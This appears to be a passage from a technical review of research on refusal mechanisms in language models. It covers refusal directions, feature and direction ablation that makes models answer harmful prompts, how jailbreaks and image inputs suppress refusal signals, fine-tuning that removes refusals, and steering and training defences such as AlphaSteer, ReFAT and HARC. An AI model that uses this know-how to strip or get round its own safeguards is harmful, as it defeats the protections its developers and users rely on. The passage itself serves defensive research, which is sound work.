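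In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusal depends on particular features by searching for sets of features whose ablation made a model answer a harmful prompt it had refused. Ablation succeeded on 33% of 861 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features changed the outcome for five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

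Many of the features Prakash and colleagues identified, including 77 of the 110 in Llama, were inactive until the ablation. When they left the inactive features out, the number of successes in Llama fell from about 600 to 372. They conclude that these features are backups that activate when others are suppressed, much like the backup neurons that Li and colleagues found in vision-language models.

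This interpretation has a problem in Llama, where about 74% of the inactive features switched on at the chat format's fixed tokens, nearly all of them at the beginning-of-text marker. That marker is the first token, and a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so its activation cannot depend on the request that follows. These features may therefore reflect a general disturbance caused by the ablation, not a backup that detects harm. The evidence is somewhat better in Gemma, where the features switched on at a wider range of tokens.

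### Stock phrases and shared directions

The wording of refusals in the training data may explain why so much of refusal depends on one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, derives this from the loss on the first token of a refusal. At the final layer, the gradient of that loss with respect to the activation is

g = Wp − w_r

where p contains the model's predicted probabilities, W contains the output vectors of all tokens, and w_r is the output vector of the correct first token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so toward w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes activations toward the same vector.

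Stable rank measures this concentration. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it equals 1 when all the rows lie along one direction. For a matrix that records the first token of each refusal, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If 80% start with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25. If the refusals are split evenly among five first tokens, it is 5.

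In a 1-billion-parameter version of Ai2's OLMo-2, Labunets found that the activation changes from such training steps partly matched the refusal direction. More varied openings were associated with a higher stable rank and made refusals harder to remove by ablating a single direction. Refusal may therefore be concentrated in one direction partly because of stock apologies in the training data. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, every unsafe input had the same answer, which could be part of why most of the variation among those inputs ended up along one direction.

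### Directions before and after tuning

If training creates the refusal direction, a direction computed before training should work poorly afterwards. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Ai2's supervised version (Tulu 3), and Meta's instruct model. They ablated directions on harmful prompts and added them on harmless ones.

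| Model tested | Source of direction | Harmful prompts refused after ablation (%) | Harmless prompts refused after addition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No intervention | 99 | 1 |
| Supervised | Supervised | 79 | 100 |
| Supervised | Base | 99 | 85 |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98 | 0 |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1 | 100 |
| Instruct | Supervised | 36 | 98 |
| Instruct | Base | 95 | 8 |

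The base model's direction had almost no effect on the instruct model. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that base-model directions transfer poorly. The supervised model is a partial exception, because the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The base direction failed to reduce refusals in that model, but this is weak evidence of poor transfer, since even the supervised model's own direction reduced them only to 79%.

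A direction for whether a statement is true transferred almost perfectly between the same models, so tuning had not rearranged all the activations. The base model also refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its direction probably reflects differences between the requests more than a tendency to refuse them.

The supervised model's direction worked much better in the instruct model. Ai2 and Meta each started from the base model, so these two models are not successive stages of one training run. The result shows that the two developers' tuning produced partly interchangeable directions.

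*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compared successive stages of training. Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were fine-tuned on Dolci, an open dataset, first with supervised training and then with DPO. A refusal direction computed from the supervised checkpoint mostly still worked after DPO. Refusals rose in the usual S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. Du and colleagues' main result compares a base model with a tuned one, while Bhalla and colleagues studied a later step. Both results would follow if a usable refusal direction forms largely during supervised tuning and then persists through further training.

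Some of the preference data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before it. The refusal direction could still produce refusals when the researchers added it.

When Bhalla and colleagues steered activations during training to try to strengthen refusal, the refusal direction became less effective. Recomputing the direction after training only partly reduced this loss. They suggest that the model learned to work around the steering. The direction remained more usable when they steered on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones.

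Changing the reward directly gave the most consistent improvement. This method replaces the reward R with R − λs, where s scores how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. It increased refusals of harmful requests without a similar increase in needless refusals. Bhalla and colleagues think it works better because it does not force the model to change at one layer.

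### Three training methods on three models

The comparison of training methods by Nguyen and colleagues covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as well as the Gemma-2-9B results given earlier.

| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak (%) | ASR, StrongREJECT (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, supervised with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
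| Llama, preference | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen, base | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, supervised with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, preference | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

As in Gemma, preference training gave the lowest attack success rate on WildJailbreak. Plain supervised training caused the most over-refusal in all three models. Adding written reasoning reduced over-refusal the most in Gemma and Qwen, but preference training reduced it more in Llama.

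The methods also produced different refusal directions. In all three models, the directions from plain supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless activations peaked in the middle or later layers under the first two methods. When training included reasoning, the difference grew gradually through the network.

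How well steering worked depended heavily on the layer. Nguyen and colleagues compared the five layers where the direction was longest relative to the activations with the five where patching had the largest effect. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering toward refusal lowered attack success by 18.8 percentage points at the first set of layers and 5.8 points at the second. In the supervised Qwen model, the drops were 28.2 and 10.8 points. Patching tends to have its largest effect near the end of a network, where few layers remain to act on the change made by steering, which may explain why steering there worked less well.

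Steering also affected general ability, and in these experiments the effect depended more on the model than on the training method. Accuracy on MMLU held steady in Gemma under all three training methods but collapsed in Llama under all three. In Qwen, it collapsed at the layers where steering reduced successful attacks most, so some of the 28.2-point drop in attack success may come from replies that no longer made sense.

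### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should have three properties:

- Refusal is distributed, meaning that it doesn't depend too heavily on one type of component.
- Steering toward safety preserves general ability.
- Developers can correct safety behaviour through small, local edits, such as steering a single attention head.

None of their nine trained models had all three properties, which they call an alignment trilemma. The preference-trained Gemma model came close on the first two, because its refusals depended on many components to a similar degree and its MMLU accuracy held steady under steering. Steering whole layers away from refusal also reduced its over-refusal from 31.2% to 20.4%, with little increase in attack success, but steering one of its attention heads increased over-refusal.

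In the supervised Llama model, by contrast, one attention head strongly suppressed refusal. Steering that head made the model repeat single tokens or the question, although the head's strong effect should have made it a good target for a local edit.

The first and third properties conflict almost by definition. If refusal depends a little on many components, editing one of them will usually have little effect, and the others may compensate. The conflict is weaker if "local" can include a whole layer, as the Gemma result shows. The second property doesn't inherently conflict with the other two, so the results describe nine models and do not establish that every training method must produce a model lacking one of the three.

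Nguyen and colleagues also count over-refusal as a failure to preserve ability, although their definition concerns the effects of steering. The preference-trained Gemma model meets the condition by that definition, and over-refusal is a serious but separate fault.

### Adversarial training over time

Adversarial training changes both a model's refusals and where in the model they are located. *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows one such training run on Mistral-7B. The method, R2D2, keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and repeatedly updates some of them against the current model. It trains the model on ordinary conversations while pushing it away from harmful answers and toward a fixed refusal.

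Lan and colleagues measured attack success by replaying a fixed set of attacks at every checkpoint and by optimising new attacks against three of the checkpoints. Annotators rated the usefulness of answers to 60 benign prompts.

| Training step | ASR, replayed attacks (%) | ASR, new attacks (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Benign prompts answered fully (%) | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
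| 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 23 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 15 | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 25 | 0 |

At step 50, no attack succeeded, but the model refused every safe XSTest prompt and answered none of the 60 benign prompts. As the model became more useful, attacks began to work again. At step 500, new attacks succeeded more than twice as often as replayed ones, so the replayed attacks underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

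Meanwhile, the best direction, meaning the one that scored highest by a method like COSMIC's among candidates whose ablation barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts, moved from layer 23 to layer 0. The best score fell from 1.94 to 1.07, and the part of it that measures whether adding the direction makes safe prompts resemble harmful ones fell from about 0.97 to 0.20. These drops suggest that the best direction moved because the late layers no longer had good candidates, rather than because an equally good one had formed at layer 0. Lan and colleagues note that late layers may still have separated harmful from harmless prompts.

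They also tested whether refusal had spread over more directions. For this they used effective rank, computed from the shares q_i of squared strength along each direction:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

The result is 1 if all the strength lies along one direction and 2 if it is split equally between two. It stayed near 1.24 throughout, equivalent to a split of about 94% to 6%. So robustness improved without a visible increase in the number of dimensions.

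But this is weak evidence against multiple refusal mechanisms. Lan and colleagues computed the rank from differences between mean activations at various layers and tokens. Averaging hides variation between prompts, and layers with larger activations count for more. A cone like those Wollschläger and colleagues found could therefore exist without raising the rank.

How far the directions rotated did not explain robustness either. The largest angle between the original and final directions was 43° under adversarial training and 53° in a comparison model trained on ordinary conversations. Yet the comparison model was much less robust, and replayed attacks still succeeded against it 58% of the time.

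### When removing a component increases refusals

Lan and colleagues then removed the best direction, or the three strongest directions at the same layer, from the adversarially trained model. At the two later checkpoints, this increased refusal, whereas removing directions that promote refusal should reduce it.

| Step | Directions removed | ASR, replayed attacks (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Benign prompts answered fully (%) |
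|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | None | 3.5 | 66.4 | 15.0 |
| 250 | One | 0.3 | 76.4 | 11.7 |
| 250 | Three | 0.0 | 98.8 | 5.0 |
| 500 | None | 25.0 | 22.8 | 25.0 |
| 500 | One | 0.3 | 36.4 | 16.7 |
| 500 | Three | 0.0 | 96.8 | 3.3 |

Lan and colleagues describe the direction as low-dimensional and "utility-coupled", meaning that it affects helpful answers as well as refusals. They do not explain in detail why removing it increases refusals, but there are at least three possible explanations.

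This effect could result from where zero falls along the direction. Suppose the average component along the direction is −6 for harmless prompts and −2 for harmful ones. Ablation sets the component to 0 for both, which is past the harmful average, so the model would refuse more prompts of both kinds. Marshall and colleagues designed their affine edit to avoid this problem.

The removed directions might also carry information the model uses to recognise a request as safe, or a signal that suppresses refusal. A difference between two averages shows how the model represents harmful and harmless prompts differently, but not which kind it treats as the default. If adversarial training made refusal the default, the model would need evidence of safety before answering, and removing that evidence would make it refuse.

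A third possibility is that the model refuses because the ablation disturbs its activations in a way that resembles an attack. Adversarial training had taught it to refuse prompts containing strange optimised text, and a disturbance at layer 0 affects everything computed afterwards. This explanation would fit the comparison run at step 500, where removing three directions raised over-refusal only from 7.6% to 10.0%.

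Some of the drop in attack success probably has little to do with refusal. At step 500, removing one direction cut attack success from 25.0% to 0.3%, while over-refusal rose by only 13.6 percentage points. The replayed attacks may have been fragile, like those that Peng and colleagues disrupted with small random weight changes. Testing new attacks against the ablated model would show how much of the protection holds up.

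The same operation had a different result at step 50. Removing three directions reduced over-refusal from 100% to 0%, but every reply to the benign prompts was empty or nonsensical. Counting only refusals would have made this look like a complete cure. Removing random directions from the same layer would help distinguish general damage from a specific effect, and an affine edit would test whether the location of zero is responsible.

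## Restoring refusal of disguised unsafe requests

If a jailbreak works because the model represents it like a safe request, moving its activations back toward the cluster of unsafe inputs should make the model refuse. Developers could use this shift as a defence. Testing it would also help settle whether the resemblance Jain and colleagues found between successful jailbreaks and safe inputs causes compliance or only results from it. If the resemblance only results from compliance, reversing it should not restore refusals.

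A large enough change to a model's representations makes it refuse almost anything, so a convincing experiment restores only what the jailbreak removed and tests whether the model still answers harmless requests.

### Putting back what the disguise removed

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) disguised 400 harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak, including optimised suffixes and hand-written templates. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, they compared the activations of each successful jailbreak with those of the original request. At all but the earliest layers, the disguise tended to move activations opposite to the refusal direction, far more than expected by chance.

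They then reset the component along that direction to its average on the undisguised requests:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(mean of undisguised harmful requests)

This has the same form as Marshall and colleagues' affine edit, but uses harmful requests instead of harmless ones. It made all four kinds of jailbreak far less successful in all three models without reducing text quality.

The rest of the model can therefore still produce a refusal under a jailbreak once this component is restored. The result is weaker evidence that the component's absence makes a jailbreak look safe, because the same reset would probably make the model refuse harmless prompts too, as happened in Arditi and colleagues' addition tests.

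### Why the shift also catches harmless requests

Suppose a model refuses when an input's component along the refusal direction exceeds 4. An ordinary harmless request has a component of 2 and a plainly harmful one has 6. A disguised harmful request has 3, and a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, has 3.5. Adding 1.5 to every input's component raises the disguised request to 4.5 and the harmless question to 5, so the model refuses both. Any uniform shift large enough to make the model refuse the disguised request will also make it refuse the harmless question, because the harmless question starts closer to the threshold.

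Refusals of harmless requests mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that safety-tuned models are especially likely to refuse harmless security tasks such as system hardening and malware analysis.

To avoid this, a defence has to use other information in the activation to determine whether, or how far, to shift it. Such a defence is called conditional, and one that treats every input alike is called unconditional.

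### Steering that spares harmless inputs

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed steering vector with one that depends on the input:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix fitted separately for each layer. Ideally, Δh is zero for harmless prompts and equals a refusal vector r for harmful ones. The vector r is the mean activation on prompts the model refused minus the mean on prompts it answered. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for the side effects of activation edits, computed r from 1,200 refused and 300 answered prompts when it reimplemented the method.

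To spare harmless prompts, Sheng and colleagues collect their activations as the columns of a matrix H_b and find the directions along which these activations have almost no component. Those directions make up the null space of H_b. A projector P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space, so PH_b is close to zero. They then set Δ = MP and choose M to minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖ + α‖MP‖

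where H_m holds the activations for harmful prompts and every column of R is r. The second term keeps the matrix small to avoid overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradient training.

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and harmless prompts vary only in the first. P then keeps only the second number. If a typical disguised request is (5, 0.5), the fitted map adds r for every 0.5 in the second number.

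| Input | Activation | After projection | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless request | (5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Disguised harmful request | (5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | r |
| Unusual harmless request | (5, 0.4) | (0, 0.4) | 0.8r |

The unusual request gets most of the refusal vector because the harmless sample contained nothing like it. The protection therefore depends on how well the sample covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies a similar constraint, found that a larger harmless sample preserved more of the model's general ability.

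A larger sample also shrinks the null space. When there are more prompts than dimensions, harmless activations usually have a small component in every direction, so no exact null space remains. Sheng and colleagues treat a fixed share of the weakest directions as null, so the intervention still slightly shifts the activations of harmless prompts.

They tested the method on seven kinds of jailbreak built from 100 harmful questions. For comparison, they also added r to every prompt and tested CAST, a conditional method that adds a refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to those of harmful prompts.

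| Model | Method | Average ASR (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Maths accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52.0 | 7.6 | 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | r added to every prompt | 0.0 | 96.0 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 19.4 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AlphaSteer | 8.1 | 8.8 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 79.4 | 2.8 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | r added to every prompt | 0.0 | 28.4 | 1 |
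| Qwen2.5-7B | CAST | 32.7 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaSteer | 2.7 | 4.4 | 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 75.3 | 18.0 | 79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | r added to every prompt | 0.6 | 94.0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CAST | 27.0 | 23.6 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlphaSteer | 1.8 | 20.8 | 79 |

Adding r to every prompt stopped nearly all attacks, but Llama and Gemma then refused almost every safe XSTest prompt. Qwen refused fewer of them, but it solved only 1% of the maths problems, so many of its XSTest replies were probably useless too. AlphaSteer stopped most attacks and raised over-refusal by at most 2.8 percentage points. It did worst on requests written in cipher, which still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama.

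CAST probably scored zero on maths because of its threshold. Sheng and colleagues think it misclassified maths problems as harmful prompts. When *HARC* tested CAST, Llama-3.1-8B still solved 58% of GSM8K problems, compared with 74% without the defence, but the average attack success rate fell only from 43.0% to 35.5%. CAST seems to have steered too often in the version that scored zero and too rarely in the version *HARC* tested.

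Later methods use other conditions for steering. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) computes one steering strength for each token. On three models, it reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer between the effect of steering and MMLU accuracy. AlphaSteer did worst on Qwen2.5-7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found little loss of ability, so its advantage may depend on the set-up. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes two other methods. AdaSteer sets the strength from both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, and SafeSwitch uses a classifier applied to the model's activations. ALTSTEER itself steers toward both refusal and a constructive alternative.

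### Subtracting the shift caused by an image

Adding an image to a harmful request can stop a vision-language model from refusing it. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, even a blank image raised the success rate of harmful requests by about 28%. Researchers can test this case more precisely because they can run the same text without the image and measure how the image shifted the activation.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, first computed a direction d of length one. It points from the mean activation of 50 harmful requests that the model refused to the mean of 50 that it answered. For a new input, they measure how far the image moved the activation along d:

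s = (h(image, text) − h(text)) · d

If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the whole shift, they subtract that part:

h′ = h − sd

Suppose the image shifts the activation by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0). Then s is 3 and the shift's length is 5, so the ratio is 0.6 and the method subtracts (3, 0). The remaining shift of (0, 4) can still carry information about what the image shows. As the model begins its reply, the method makes this correction once at each layer where the ratio is high enough.

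On HADES, a set of harmful requests paired with images, the defence cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 12.4% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 71.7% to 2.1% in ShareGPT4V-7B and from 31.7% to 6.1% in InternVL-Chat-19B. Scores on three tests of general ability changed little or not at all. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.4% of these requests without the defence, so there was little to improve.

Changing the threshold in LLaVA shows the downside of shifting more inputs. ScienceQA is a set of school science questions, and RedTeam2K is another collection of harmful requests.

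| Threshold | ASR, HADES (%) | ASR, RedTeam2K (%) | Accuracy, ScienceQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.9 | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| 0.5 | 51.8 | 41.6 | 64.0 |
| 0.3 | 16.4 | 29.8 | 64.0 |
| 0.2 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 21.3 | 61.1 |
| 0 | 11.4 | 20.9 | 59.3 |

Below 0.2, the defence stops few more attacks and starts to affect ordinary questions. None of the three ability tests was designed to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they don't measure how the defence affects such requests, which is the harder part of the trade-off.

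Wei and colleagues also tested causation by both removing and adding the shift. Removing half of the shift along d in LLaVA lowered the attack success rate on HADES to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered the rate to the 12.4% reported above. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. When they added the average shift of successful jailbreaks to harmful requests that the model had refused, the model answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% for a random direction. This is strong evidence that movement along d controls refusal in this model.

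However, d does not point toward the safe cluster. In all three models, the activations formed three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. In LLaVA, the main axis of variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the second axis separated refusals from answers. Many of the answers to harmful requests contained warnings about danger or illegality, so the models seem to have represented the requests as harmful and still answered. Most of these requests still had openly harmful text, making them less disguised than many text jailbreaks, which may be why the models did not represent them as safe.

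### Strengthening refusal in the weights

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, built a push toward refusal into the model's weights. They call the method rank-one safety injection (ROSI). It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + αŝw̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the difference-in-means direction scaled to length one, which they computed from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The vector w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input a, the new output is

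W′a = Wa + α(w̄·a)ŝ

w̄·a is the average of the entries of Wa. If the old output Wa is (1, 2, 3), the average is 2, so with α = 0.5 the edit adds ŝ once. The size of the edit varies between inputs, but nothing in the formula makes it larger for harmful ones. The average could be negative for some inputs, which would push them away from refusal. In practice, the method is close to adding the refusal direction for every input, at a strength low enough that the model still answers ordinary requests.

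Abu Shairah and colleagues tested nine safety-trained models. These are five of them:

| Model | ASR, WildJailbreak: before (%) | ASR, WildJailbreak: after (%) | Ordinary requests answered: before (%) | Ordinary requests answered: after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8 | 1.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91.8 | 58.8 | 98.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.2 | 43.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
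| Yi-6B | 89.4 | 44.6 | 99.6 | 97.7 |

MMLU accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points in each of the nine models. The ordinary requests came from a general instruction dataset, so the results show little about harmless requests that sound dangerous. Many jailbreaks still worked against Qwen and Yi. A stronger intervention would probably stop more of them, but Sheng and colleagues' results suggest it would greatly increase over-refusal.

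The team also applied the edit to four Dolphin models, which their developer had trained to ignore safety rules. To find a useful direction, they had to add an instruction to refuse harmful requests while recording the activations, which they removed for the tests. In a Dolphin version of Qwen2.5-3B, the edit raised the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 50.0% to 86.0%. Without the instruction during recording, the edit lowered that share to 33.6%. The difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts is therefore not always a refusal direction, and in this model it was one only when the prompt made the model refuse.

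Restoring refusals of plain harmful requests did not always protect against disguised ones. After the edit, the Dolphin version of Llama-3.1-8B replied safely to 100% of the plain requests, up from 65.8%, but a set of persona jailbreaks still succeeded 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%.

### Training the model to refuse without the signal

If jailbreaks succeed by removing the refusal signal, training can also teach the model to refuse when that signal is missing. Yu and colleagues call this refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). On each harmful training request, they remove the refusal direction from the activations with probability p, and train the model to refuse either way. The loss, averaged over the training data, is

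−p log P(refusal | harmful, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful) − log P(helpful answer | harmless)

They recompute the direction every four training steps because training keeps changing the activations. After training, the model runs with no intervention.

The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The rewritten attacks come from a second model that keeps rewording a request until the attack succeeds. In the ablation test, the researchers set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless requests.

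| Model | Further training | ASR, optimised suffixes (%) | ASR, rewritten requests (%) | ASR, ablation (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 7.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 11.6 |
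| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 10.8 |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 18.8 | 11.3 |

ReFAT reduced attacks much more than ordinary training did, with similar or lower over-refusal. MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the original. The results may somewhat understate over-refusal, because the training data included 150 XSTest prompts and the test used other prompts from the same set. ReFAT also required about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, the adversarial training method that Lan and colleagues tracked over time.

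Training that only simulated the loss of this direction made real jailbreaks less successful, so losing the direction is probably an important part of how jailbreaks work. The ablation results suggest that the trained models rely less on that direction and use other information about the request. Like Labunets's results, they also suggest that training affects how strongly refusal depends on one direction.

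Some optimised prompts still worked against the trained Llama model. They often led it to reply in another language or an informal dialect, whereas Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions.

### Training harm and refusal signals together

A model can also recognise harm without refusing, so *HARC* trains the model's harm and refusal signals to both respond to harmful requests. In its measurements, persona jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harm signal intact. Rewritten requests did the opposite, and requests disguised as code weakened both signals.

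Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let p_ref be the similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

so training raises each similarity until it reaches a margin m. If m were 0.5, similarities of 0.4 and 0.1 would give a loss of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. For a harmless prompt, the loss is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both similarities down to zero or below. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where the harm signal often returns. Two further terms train explicit refusals and keep replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

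Each term contains only one of the two similarities, so the loss strengthens both signals without directly making one depend on the other. The two directions still became more alike in the trained layers. The test used four kinds of jailbreak, and the last column averages five ability tests.

| Model | Method | Average ASR (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
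| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised refusal training | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Representation bending | 7.8 | 87.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised refusal training | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Representation bending | 1.9 | 100.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

Representation bending, which pushes the safe and unsafe regions apart, stopped slightly more attacks than HARC but made the models refuse nearly every safe XSTest prompt. HARC lowered over-refusal on XSTest below its original level, probably because its loss also weakens both signals on harmless prompts. On CoCoNot, a second over-refusal test, HARC lowered the rate in Qwen and raised it slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%. Combining HARC with DPO cut average attack success in Llama to 1.5% but did worse than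 HARC alone in Qwen.

Requests disguised as code remained the main weakness. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. A likely reason is that the training data contained few or no harmful requests written as code, so training rarely applied the loss to their activations. *HARC* instead argues that these activations give the loss little gradient because they are nearly perpendicular to both directions, but the gradient of a cosine similarity is largest when two vectors are perpendicular. Further training on about 160 harmful examples also undid the protection.

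### Keeping refusals through later fine-tuning

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a null-space constraint to keep later fine-tuning from removing a model's refusals. Its method, GuardSpace, applies the constraint to harmful inputs, whereas AlphaSteer applies it to harmless ones.

GuardSpace keeps most of each weight matrix fixed and trains two small matrices, B and A. A projector P removes the part of an input that lies along directions used by harmful prompts. If the columns of X are activations for those prompts, PX = 0, and so

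(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

where W′ is the fixed part. Whatever B and A learn, the layer's output for these prompts stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also start B and A from the components of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems mixed with 10% harmful examples, then measured the share of unsafe replies to new harmful prompts.

| Fine-tuning method | Unsafe replies (%) | Maths accuracy (%) |
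|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 |
| GuardSpace without the projector | 52.0 | 28.6 |
| GuardSpace without the special starting point | 5.2 | 26.2 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the projector. Fine-tuning therefore seems to remove refusals here by changing how layers respond to the directions that harmful prompts use. The constraint needs enough examples to work well. With 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of replies were unsafe, compared with 4–6% with more than 220.

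The equation does not guarantee anything for inputs outside the sample. A disguised request whose activations lie mostly along other directions would be less protected. The main tests used undisguised harmful prompts, and they measured task accuracy but not whether the fine-tuned models refused more harmless requests.

### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers have defeated several representation-based defences by adapting their attacks to them. *HARC* reports no tests against attackers who know how its training works.

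Wei and colleagues tested their defence on 100 examples against an attacker with full access to it. Attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time, compared with 12% for an attacker unaware of the defence. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of image attack on one model.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, rebuilt a defence that had failed against an adaptive attack. The original checked a prompt's activations for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak, each at a single layer. The new version measures similarity to the refusal direction at several layers and tokens, which gives a profile z of 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the profile is:

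distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the average profile of a set of ordinary prompts and Σ describes how their profiles vary. A prompt with a large distance is a likely jailbreak, even if no single similarity looks suspicious. Calibration needs only plain harmless and harmful prompts, with no examples of jailbreaks.

The rebuilt defence reached an AUROC of 0.99 against the attack that had broken the original, meaning it ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary prompt 99% of the time. When Derya and Sunar gave an attacker full knowledge of the new defence, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

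## What a successful intervention does and does not show

An intervention can change refusals through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. An intervention that restores refusals can therefore work as a defence without showing why the model normally refuses.

### Control, natural use and training

The statement that a direction causes refusal can mean three different things:

- **Control:** changing activations along the direction changes refusals.
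- **Natural use:** the unmodified model relies on its activations along the direction to decide whether to refuse.
- **Training mechanism:** safety fine-tuning makes the model refuse by changing activations along the direction.

Suppose a model refuses when 2a + b exceeds 4, where a and b are an activation's components along two directions. On ordinary prompts a is always 0, while b is 1 for harmless requests and 6 for harmful ones. Setting a to 3 makes the model refuse everything, so a controls refusal, but the unmodified model's refusals on ordinary prompts depend only on b. Suppose also that b had the same values before safety training, and training only lowered the threshold from 10 to 4. Training then made the model refuse harmful requests without changing b, even though those refusals depend on b.

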